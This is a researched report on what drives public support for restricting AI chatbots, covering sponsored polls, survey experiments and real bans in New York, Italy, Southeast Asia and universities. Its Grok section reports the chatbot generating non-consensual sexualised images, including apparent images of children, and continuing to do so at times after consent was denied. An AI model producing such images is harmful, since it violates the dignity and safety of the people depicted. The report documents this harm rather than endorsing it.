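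### Two sponsors, one polling firm

The American dispute over whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws is a good test of how sponsors affect poll results, because opposing groups hired the same polling firm, Morning Consult, within a month of each other. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, announced that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development, based on a poll of 1,978 registered voters in late November 2025. In December, Morning Consult polled 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. According to *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), voters believed by two to one that states should be able to pass their own AI rules.

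Both results can be true, because a voter may like the idea of one good national law and still want states to act until Congress passes it. But each sponsor chose the question that favoured its side. TechNet also reports that 69% consider a single standard important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies". That wording includes a popular reason to say yes, and a voter who cares about small businesses could agree without having thought about state laws.

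Annenberg, a university research centre, asked more plainly in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead in regulating AI. It found that 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. TechNet is therefore right that more people prefer national leadership, but its 75% figure doesn't show how many have no firm view. Letting the federal government lead is also different from forbidding states to act.

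Polls by child-safety campaigners find even larger majorities. The Institute for Family Studies, which studies and promotes family life, commissioned a 2025 YouGov poll of 2,000 Americans and reported it in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. Respondents chose whether Congress should give priority to stopping state laws that could "burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or to protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety per cent chose protecting children, and the institute calls its results "a mandate".

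The question compares the worst harms to children with the convenience of an industry, and it asks respondents to choose between two things that Congress could do together. In November 2025, the same institute and pollster asked about an actual proposal to block state AI laws through a military spending bill. According to Public Citizen, 57% opposed it and 19% supported it. That is still a ratio of three to one, but much lower than the nine to one on the other question.

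A May 2025 poll for Common Sense Media shows a similar drop within one survey. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 86% of voters preferred an approach that protects children from dangers online, while 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth. But just under three in five opposed the moratorium on state laws then before Congress, according to Public Citizen. Support for protecting children is a poor guide to support for a specific measure that its sponsors say protects children.

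Other polls tell respondents where each party stands. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, told voters that Republicans wanted to block state AI laws and Democrats opposed this, and summarised both parties' arguments before asking what should happen. Voters who know little about the subject can then follow their party, so the answers partly measure party loyalty. This may still be realistic, since voters would hear much the same in a campaign.

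Independent pollsters face these problems too. According to a note to a 2026 Fox News poll, question wording and order can influence results, in addition to sampling error.

### How support can be wide but shallow

Voters can sincerely support a restriction when asked about it but give it little further thought. When Change Research asked parents of schoolchildren an open question about their concerns, parents mentioned violence and bullying far more often than anything else. Other common answers were the cost of supplies and clothing, the content of lessons, and technology in the classroom, including AI. A politician with limited time would find more urgent concerns than classroom technology in these answers.

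People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, especially if they haven't thought much about the subject. Pollsters call this agreement bias. Three of the Institute for Family Studies' four questions asked people to agree or disagree, and about 90% agreed each time. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) used the same format for its questions on harm. In that poll, 69% agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63% agreed that it will expose young people to harmful content.

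The bias can favour either side of an argument. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from the free speech organisation FIRE, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation of AI. At least 44% must have had both concerns, but a campaigner could quote either figure alone.

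Agreement bias can't explain every large majority. Voters in the Fox poll had to choose between two positions, as did respondents to the Institute for Family Studies' question about Congress's priorities. It also seems unlikely that most people who say sexual chatbots should be off limits to children would change their minds if the question had a better format.

Mentioning the drawbacks of a restriction can reduce support for it, but how a poll describes the restriction matters at least as much. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to have limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation seemed riskier to 43% and strict regulation to 33%, while 23% were not sure. Fox's poll also mentioned China, yet 80% favoured caution, compared with 57% of the Napolitan respondents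 who took a side. Napolitan's option of "strict government regulations" sounds more likely to have drawbacks than Fox's "careful approach".

Some drawbacks hardly reduce support for AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey that Public Citizen cites, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But slower development is a distant drawback, and people who already think AI is moving too fast may not see it as one. None of these polls included a question about whether people would support a rule that took away a chatbot they use themselves.

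Many people also doubt the politicians who would write the rules. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Someone with those views may tell a pollster that AI needs regulation but still oppose the first bill Congress produces.

Shallow support can still be stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, and the share of all respondents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed, from 65% to 68%. Even among people who used AI often, 63% held this view in the summer. Opinion on a more concrete matter changed much faster, with opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rising from 49% to 61% in the same four months.

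## Experiments on what moves people to support restriction

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. Agreement also rose with age, education, income and knowledge of AI. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

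Worry about AI may lead people to support restricting it, but the same pattern would appear if people who already want rules exaggerate the dangers, or if general pessimism produces both answers. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that someone who strongly believes AI spreads misinformation has a 55.8% chance of fearing that AI will become uncontrollable. The first fear may contribute to the second, or pessimists may just agree with both statements. Statistical controls help a little. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses trust and perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI down or banning some of it, and controls for income, politics, education and exposure to news about AI. But no set of controls covers everything that might make a person both worried about AI and inclined to support rules.

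A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers choose at random who reads about a danger, so the two groups differ beforehand only by luck, and a large difference in their answers afterwards must come from the reading. Such experiments are uncommon. Of the 251 publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

### One feeling about risk and benefit

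People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits, although risks and benefits often go together, since people rarely keep a dangerous product that is useless. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern to people's feelings about the technology. Slovic, Melissa Finucane and others proposed in 2000 that people judge both risks and benefits by consulting a single overall feeling, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Someone who reads about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide may conclude that chatbots are also bad at explaining algebra, even though the story didn't mention algebra.

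*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the 2000 experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a text about either the risks or the benefits, and then rated both again. A text describing high risks lowered the benefit ratings by about 1.0 point on average, and one describing low risks raised them by 0.7. A text describing high benefits lowered the risk ratings by 0.6, but one describing low benefits did not raise them.

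The researchers acknowledge that they did not show that feelings caused these changes. Readers could have reached the same answers by reasoning, for instance by assuming that a badly designed product is both dangerous and ineffective. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found that how strongly risk and benefit ratings are linked depends partly on people's ability to question a first intuition.

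The evidence on AI is correlational. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues had 1,100 Germans each rate 15 of 71 statements about AI's future, such as "AI raises living standards". Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation between statements in how positively people judged them. Benefit had a larger standardised weight (0.71) than risk (−0.50). The 96.4% is so high partly because the researchers averaged the answers for each statement, which removes most of the disagreement between people. None of the ratings concerned restriction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) reports that perceived risk and benefit were inversely related among both experts and the public.

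Pew's 2025 survey of Americans doesn't fit this pattern. In it, 57% of adults rated AI's risks as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% would have given both, and 15% did. Americans who saw high benefits were about as likely as anyone else to see high risks. The comparison is crude because it reduces the ratings to "high" and "not high", but it suggests that many Americans judge AI's risks and benefits separately.

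### Fears for other people

The third-person effect, which W. Phillips Davison described in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1983, has two parts. People tend to think others are more easily influenced than themselves, and they act on this belief, for example by supporting censorship. A retired teacher might trust herself to notice when ChatGPT invents a quotation, but want the chatbot restricted because she thinks her neighbours would not.

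In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a national survey of 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents thought they could use ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people could. Those who saw the largest gap between their own ability and other people's were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more likely to support teaching people to use it well. One possible reason is that people who feel skilled with a chatbot would lose more if the government restricted it. The perceived gap was related to how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew.

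Taiwanese survey data from 2024 also give the theory little support. Respondents in three generations thought that AI's risks affected others more than themselves, but the size of this gap did not predict whether they wanted legal rules.

Researchers have argued about the second part of the theory for decades. *Another Point of View* collects essays on it by Julie Andsager, Stephen Banning and others. In the introduction, the editor accepts that people usually expect others to be more easily influenced, and that this expectation often goes with support for restrictions, but warns that neither finding shows that one causes the other. People who consider themselves better than average may also like telling others what to do, or a few memorable stories about media harm could produce both the expectation and the wish for rules.

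Researchers usually measure the gap by subtracting the influence people see on themselves from the influence they see on others. Suppose one person rates ChatGPT's harm to others at 8 out of 10 and its harm to herself at 2, while another gives 8 and 7. Their gaps are 6 and 1, but both think others are in serious danger, and both might want a ban for that reason alone. Across a survey, people who see more harm to others will tend to have larger gaps, so the gap can appear to predict support for a ban even if the comparison with oneself plays no part.

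An experiment could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the participants how well other people actually spot a chatbot's errors, then asking everyone about restrictions. Chung and colleagues did not randomise anything, so their evidence is correlational. Fu and Li (2026) also report correlational evidence in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, from 726 questionnaires on AI-generated misinformation.

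### When one harm stands for the whole technology

The political scientist Robert Entman argued in 1993 that news reports shape opinion by selecting some aspects of a subject and making them prominent, a process called framing. A newspaper can present the same chatbot as a patient tutor or as a cheating tool. Readers who often see chatbots presented as cheating tools may think of cheating when a pollster mentions AI, even if the question is about medicine.

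Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, come closest to testing what moves people to support restricting generative AI. In June 2024 they randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, another about campaigns using it to run their operations, and a third about campaigns using it to reach voters. The fourth read nothing. Participants then said whether they wanted an immediate, temporary ban on building and using powerful AI. Support was 29% in the group that read nothing and 38% in the group that read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the true effect of reading about deception is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points.

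Later that month the researchers tested whether voters would punish the party responsible. Among 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, reading that a party had used AI deceptively did not significantly lower any group's opinion of that party. But it did make Democrats more likely to support halting AI, whichever party was to blame. Among those who had read nothing, 39% of Republicans supported a halt, compared with 28% of Democrats. The researchers worry that parties can therefore use fakes without losing much support, while the public turns against AI in general. They recommend rules aimed at deception, since a general halt would also end uses that voters mind much less.

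The comparison group in this experiment read nothing, so the nine-point effect may reflect new information as well as emphasis. A pure framing experiment would give everyone the same facts and vary only the emphasis. Even so, the result shows that a story about one misuse can make people want to stop a whole technology. The warning about lost learning similarly raised parents' support for banning AI tools for students. Neither experiment tested a story about cheating or hallucination.

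Information about a danger doesn't always change what people want the government to do. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes earlier experiments on automation. In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that reading about automation's risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. In a series of studies by Baobao Zhang, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk to jobs but not their policy preferences. Correcting a false belief about how many students cheat might likewise not change support for a ban.

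### Which AI systems people would prohibit

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a described case at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) used one to compare economic and moral reasons for prohibiting AI. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China each saw five pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited.

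The algorithms differed in seven ways. Two were economic: the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs, and whether the algorithm created new jobs. Four were moral or social: what the algorithm did with users' data, how easy it was to understand, whether it discriminated, and whether it made choices between humans and things. The seventh was where the algorithm would be used, for instance in a factory or the justice system.

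The features varied independently, so an algorithm that looked dangerous was no more likely than any other to threaten jobs. Ehret could therefore compare how often people prohibited algorithms with and without a given feature, averaging over the other features. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
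| High risk of unemployment, compared with none | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 (for a somewhat high risk) |
| Creates new jobs, compared with none | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 (weak evidence) |
| Takes users' data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 (not significant) | +9 (weak evidence) | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |

In every country, people were more likely to want an algorithm prohibited if it caused job losses, and less likely if it created jobs. The countries differed more on moral questions. German, British and Chilean respondents also objected more than Chinese and Indian ones to algorithms that are hard to understand. Where the algorithm was used, and whether it chose between humans and things, made no clear difference.

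Ehret concludes that moral objections vastly outweigh economic benefits. People in Germany and Britain were more likely than average to prohibit an algorithm with the worst version of all four moral features, even if it created jobs and threatened none, although the British evidence was weak. But this compares four moral features with two economic ones. The table includes two moral features, privacy and discrimination, and two economic ones. Ignoring whether each effect raises or lowers support for prohibition, the moral effects total 39 points in Germany and the economic effects 28. In Britain the totals are almost equal (24 and 25). The economic total is larger in the other three countries, at 20 to 12 in Chile, 20 to 13 in China and 14 to 10 in India. Jobs therefore seem to matter about as much as privacy and discrimination in Britain, and more in the three poorer countries.

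The country differences are uncertain because the average country contributed fewer than 200 people, all volunteers on online panels. The Indian sample was 70% male and mostly urban and educated. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair even if they would have allowed both, so the results show what makes an algorithm less acceptable but not how many people want prohibitions. When Ehret had the same people rate each algorithm separately on a seven-point scale, the pattern was much the same.

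Respondents also lose nothing by prohibiting an imaginary algorithm. A real law might take away a program they use, it would need enforcing, and politicians and companies would argue over it. The experiment took place three years before ChatGPT's release and did not include false information or cheating among its features, so it can't show how much either complaint matters compared with the fear of losing a job.

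Lundgren and Tallberg's survey included a newer and much larger conjoint experiment, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People chose between proposed regulations that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This implies that when two proposals differed in this respect, people chose the safety-first one roughly six times in ten. The preferences for government control and international rules were about a quarter as strong.

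Safety came first in all seven countries, although the Chinese result was not statistically significant. It also came first whether the proposal concerned AI in workplaces, policing or war. The experiment did not cover schools or the news.

People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety. Lundgren and Tallberg present this as a mechanism behind people's preferences, but they randomised the proposals and not respondents' perceptions of risk, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

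### What using ChatGPT changed

Surveys show that people who use AI worry about it less than people who don't, but they don't show whether using it reduces worry. Haslberger and two co-authors tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. They randomly assigned 504 to do three tasks with ChatGPT's help and 537 to do them without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. To encourage effort, the researchers paid a bonus to the top tenth of each group.

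People who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to consider it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Fear of losing one's job did not change on average. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

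Using ChatGPT did increase support for state-funded training, and somewhat increased support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. Users also placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people felt safe themselves but realised that others might lose out. They proposed this explanation only after their original prediction failed, and they did not test it directly. If it is right, some people who worry about AI and jobs may want help for workers more than restrictions on chatbots.

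All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT weekly. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who refuse to try a chatbot, who may be among the strongest supporters of a ban. The researchers also chose tasks that would show what ChatGPT can do. Tasks that exposed its problems, such as checking invented references or marking suspiciously similar essays, might have had the opposite effect.

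Even a lasting effect of this size would change public opinion only slightly. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose by 26 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, so if each new user became 10 points less likely to want limits on AI, overall support for limits would fall by less than three points.

It is unknown whether the effect lasts. The survey took a median of 28 minutes, so participants gave their opinions soon after finishing the tasks. Jungherr's participants also gave theirs in the same survey in which they read about deception. The effect of a single text may fade within days. Jungherr and colleagues argue, however, that real campaigns could have a larger effect than their short descriptions, because people see emotional images repeatedly and discuss them with friends. Some effects do persist. Costello's team found that people who had talked to a chatbot still believed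 less in conspiracy theories two months later. To find out whether the effect on support for restrictions also persists, researchers would need to question the same participants again after several weeks, when they have had time to use chatbots and read other news about them.

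## Bans that have been tried

An authority that imposes a ban usually has to give its reasons in public, while survey respondents can support one without saying why. Those reasons are a useful check on the polls and experiments. The check is imperfect because a school district or regulator can act only within its own powers, so it may cite the harm its rules cover and leave out the one that worries its officials most.

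### New York's first ban

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release. The news came out on 3 January 2023, but a spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, told GovTech that the department had acted in December because schools asked it to. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* gives the official reasons as "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about "the safety and accuracy of content". Lyle added that the tool does not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. The department's statement did not mention cheating, although teachers often talked about it.

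Los Angeles, the country's second largest school district, had blocked ChatGPT a few weeks earlier and did give academic honesty as its reason. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed.

New York's block covered only the department's devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on a phone or home computer. Schools could also apply for access. No published study seems to have measured whether pupils used ChatGPT less or cheated less during the block.

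New York City's ban on ChatGPT in schools lasted about four months. In May 2023 the schools chancellor, Banks, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the initial response had been justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students. By then the department had talked to technology companies and to teachers already using AI, including some at a Queens middle school where pupils asked ChatGPT questions and researched whether its answers were right. Teachers' opinions helped to start the ban and to end it. The wider public played little part in either decision, and few adults had tried a chatbot at the time.

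### The return of school bans in 2026

Public pressure was much more important the second time. In March 2026 the department proposed guidance that left most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, the backlash was so strong that the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark". The one-year moratorium followed on 2 September. Hidalgo (2026) attributes it to parents ("Parents forced this") in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC.

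Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, said parents were upset because "all they hear are these horror stories" (Taitt, *No AI until high school*). He called AI "a very dangerous thing" himself, so he was not dismissing the parents. His explanation fits the experiments in which a single story about misuse made people more willing to halt AI in general.

The moratorium bars pupils from directly using any software with generative AI through the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The department's policy page, introduced by *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, warns that the software can produce inaccurate or biased information, make it easier for students "to bypass thinking they need to do themselves", and interfere with human contact and hands-on learning. Cheating is again not among the stated reasons.

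High schools have looser rules. Up to 50,000 students may take part in trials of five approved tools, each under a teacher's supervision and usually for less than an hour a week. One tool, Edia, coaches students through maths problems and prompts them to explain their reasoning, but students may not use it for homework. Hidalgo reports that ChatGPT, Claude and companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are blocked in every grade. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it, although Banks had praised the Queens school in 2023 for experimenting with AI grading. The New York City Mayor's Office lists exceptions for pupils with disabilities, those learning English and those on career courses such as computer science.

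Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium later the same day, covering generative AI on district devices for an estimated 378,000 students. The announcement surprised some district officials. Parents who had come to a meeting to ask for a ban had to revise their speeches as they read them, to give thanks instead.

Neither policy can stop a child from using ChatGPT to do homework on a home computer. That limits what the moratoriums can achieve, because the study of Chinese pupils traced most of their lost learning to outsourced homework. The effect will also be hard to measure. New York's rule covers every pupil through eighth grade, so the city has no similar group without the ban for comparison. Campaigners also complain that the policy lacks measures for evaluating the tools it allows. The coalition reviewing the policy is due to make its recommendations in April 2027. Mills Rodrigo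 expects organised opposition if either district relaxes its rules as it did in 2023.

### Italy's legal grounds

Italy's ban came from a regulator. The Garante, the national data protection authority, opened an investigation on its own initiative after heavy media coverage of ChatGPT and a data breach on 20 March 2023 that exposed users' personal data and conversations. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, give the authority's four findings in this order:

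1. OpenAI did not tell people how it collected and used their data.
2. It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
4. It did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13, and younger children could receive unsuitable answers.

Inaccurate answers were therefore the third of four objections, and this one covered only information about people, because the authority was enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A false claim that a named teacher had been to prison would come under the GDPR, but a wrong date for a battle would not. The authority had checked for errors, and its press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), refers to tests that confirmed the mismatch with the facts.

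The conditions for lifting the ban show how little the authority could demand on accuracy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and let them request corrections of false statements about themselves. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI could delete the person's data instead. It did not have to make ChatGPT hallucinate less. Returning users also had to pass an age check, which at first relied on the age they typed in. OpenAI had until the end of May to submit a plan for a stronger check.

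ChatGPT returned on 28 April, a month after the ban began. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with changes to the product, including a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The ban was fairly successful by the authority's own aims.

The attempt to punish OpenAI went worse. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) still listed inaccuracy among the authority's original concerns, but the authority penalised OpenAI for the unreported data breach, the missing legal basis, poor transparency, the lack of age checks and the failure to run an information campaign it had ordered. It may have left inaccuracy out of the penalised violations because it had sent its files on continuing violations to its Irish counterpart.

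In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator, and Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court therefore held that the Garante should have handed the case over. It never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*), so it did not decide whether inaccurate answers violate the GDPR.

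By March 2026, no other European data protection authority had reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. Italy was still blocking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose developer had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. How long a block lasted seems to have depended more on the developer's cooperation than on the seriousness of the original findings.

### What happened to Italian programmers

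The Italian ban produced the best evidence on the economic effects of losing a chatbot. In the later version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky followed 36,374 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared 27–30 March 2023, just before the ban, with 3–6 April, just after it began. Their estimate is a difference between two differences:

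effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

If programmers everywhere do less in April, the second bracket removes that change. The main outcome is whether a person did anything productive on GitHub on a given day, such as adding code or closing an issue (a reported fault or unfinished task). Accounts opened in 2017 or later counted as less experienced, which is a rough measure because an experienced programmer can open a new account.

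| Effect of the ban, in percentage points | Less experienced | Experienced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of any output in a day, first two working days | +2.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Chance of any output in a day, first four working days | +1.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Chance of closing an issue in a day, first four working days | +0.3 | −0.4 |

Less experienced users normally produced something on about 23% of days, so the first effect is an increase of roughly 10%. Projects also accepted more of their contributions. Experienced users normally closed an issue on only 2% of days, so a drop of 0.4 points means they did so about a fifth less often. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to repair, while experts used it productively for debugging. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted the beginners.

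There is some doubt about the gain for beginners. In the sample as a whole, most of the ban's estimated 1.2-point effect on the chance of output came from a 1.0-point fall in the comparison countries, and Italian output itself hardly rose. Easter fell on 9 April that year, and many schools and universities in Spain and Austria closed for the whole week before it, while Italian schools mostly stayed open until the Thursday. If many of the newer accounts belonged to students, holidays could explain part of the result. To check for seasonal effects, the researchers repeated the analysis on two activities for which ChatGPT is no help, creating wiki pages and making projects public, and concluded that such effects are unlikely to drive their findings. But both activities are probably much rarer than adding code, so the test could miss a modest holiday effect.

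The two versions of the paper seem to contradict each other because they emphasise different measures. The earlier version reported that Italian output fell by about half. The researchers still find a result that agrees with this when they count only releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to use.

Some Italians looked for a way round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a scale where the busiest day scores 100. Over the week, they averaged 21 points higher than expected. Because people who search for a VPN may not use one, the researchers also examined Tor, a network that conceals where users are. The number of people entering it through hidden access points, which are harder to block, was about 9% higher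 than expected that week, while ordinary Tor use rose only slightly. These figures don't measure how many Italians reached ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools on their networks, so the ban probably affected people more at work than at home. The programming results cover only the first days of a ban that everyone could expect to be short, and the models of 2023 wrote far worse code than today's.

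### The blocks on Grok

The dispute over Grok concerned fake images that harm people without deceiving anyone. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could post a photograph of a woman and have Grok edit it so that she appeared undressed. Some did the same with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

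| Country | Block began | Access restored | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February, on conditions | About three weeks |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days |
| Philippines | Mid-January | 21 January | About a week |

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices and found X's replies inadequate because they relied on users to report abuse. Philippine officials emphasised the danger to children. None of the three governments based its block on hallucination or needed a poll to justify it. Indonesia and Malaysia applied their existing strict laws on obscene material to a new way of producing it.

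xAI, the company behind Grok, first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which still left it open to anyone willing to pay. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else, and that it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after assurances about safeguards. Indonesia did so after X sent written commitments, and reserved the right to block Grok again. The changes were incomplete, however. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images even when they told it that the person had not consented.

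Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general also put pressure on the company by opening investigations in the same week, so nobody can tell how much the three Asian governments' blocks achieved by themselves. The blocks gave victims limited direct protection, because people could get round them with a VPN, and X, where the images circulated, stayed open. A man in another country could still make a fake of a woman in Jakarta. If the blocks helped her, they did so mainly by pushing the company to change the product for everyone.

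### Enforcing rules on AI cheating

Many universities also began with bans and later relaxed them. In February 2023 the University of Hong Kong told students not to use ChatGPT in their courses without a teacher's written permission, and by the autumn it was providing AI tools itself. Universities now commonly leave the decision to teachers. A university still has to find out who broke whatever rule applies, and many have bought detection software to do this.

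AI detectors look for statistical signs of machine writing, such as predictability, because language models tend to choose likely words. But people with a small vocabulary also write predictably. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Those detectors are old and the sample was small, so the figure is weak evidence about any product on sale now. The study does show that a detector can be accurate for one group of students and very inaccurate for another. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests it had caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

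Even a good detector of AI-written text produces many false accusations if most students are honest. Suppose that chatbots wrote 60 of 1,000 essays, and that the software catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 940. It flags 48 AI-written essays and about 9 honest ones, so roughly one accusation in six is false. If it wrongly flagged 4% of the honest essays, or about 38, then 44% of the accusations would be false. The share of false accusations rises as fewer students cheat. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company, in August 2023 after a similar calculation. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and an error rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false accusations.

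Accused students struggle to defend themselves against detection software that gives only a percentage. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and some students waited months for their results. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have cheated, but the investigations could not establish guilt. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. Teachers can avoid relying on detectors by asking students to explain their work in person, looking at earlier drafts or holding supervised exams, but all of these take more of the teacher's time.

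### Laws on children's access

Most new laws on chatbots and children require companies to change how their products treat young users, but still let children use them. The laws followed lawsuits by parents who blamed Character.ai and OpenAI for their children's suicides.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | A parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI | In force since October 2025 |
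| California, SB 243 | Suicide protocols on companion chatbots, and for known minors, reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia, online safety codes | Age checks where chatbots can produce sexual content or material encouraging self-harm | In force since March 2026 |
| California, AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for minors unless they are not foreseeably capable of certain harms | Vetoed in October 2025 |
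| United States, GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors, and age checks for all users | Introduced in the Senate in October 2025 |

Governor Gavin Newsom received the two Californian bills at the same time. He signed the one that regulates what companion chatbots do and vetoed the one that would have restricted who may use them, saying it was so broad that it could amount to a total ban for minors. Polls find large majorities in favour of age limits, but this support did not prevent the veto.

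Italy's consent rule comes closest to a general age limit. It covers all AI, including homework help and companions. But parents who want their child to keep up with classmates can consent, so the pressure on families remains. Age-based rules also require companies to know which users are children. The GUARD Act would do this by checking adults' ages too, so adults would give up some privacy for a measure meant to protect children.

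In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws. The order also proposed national legislation to override those laws, but exempted child safety protections. Much of American chatbot law is still unsettled because state legislatures have taken up so many bills.

### Whether the two common complaints lead to bans

The cases broadly support the idea that cheating and false information lead to rules inside institutions, while national bans rest on other harms.

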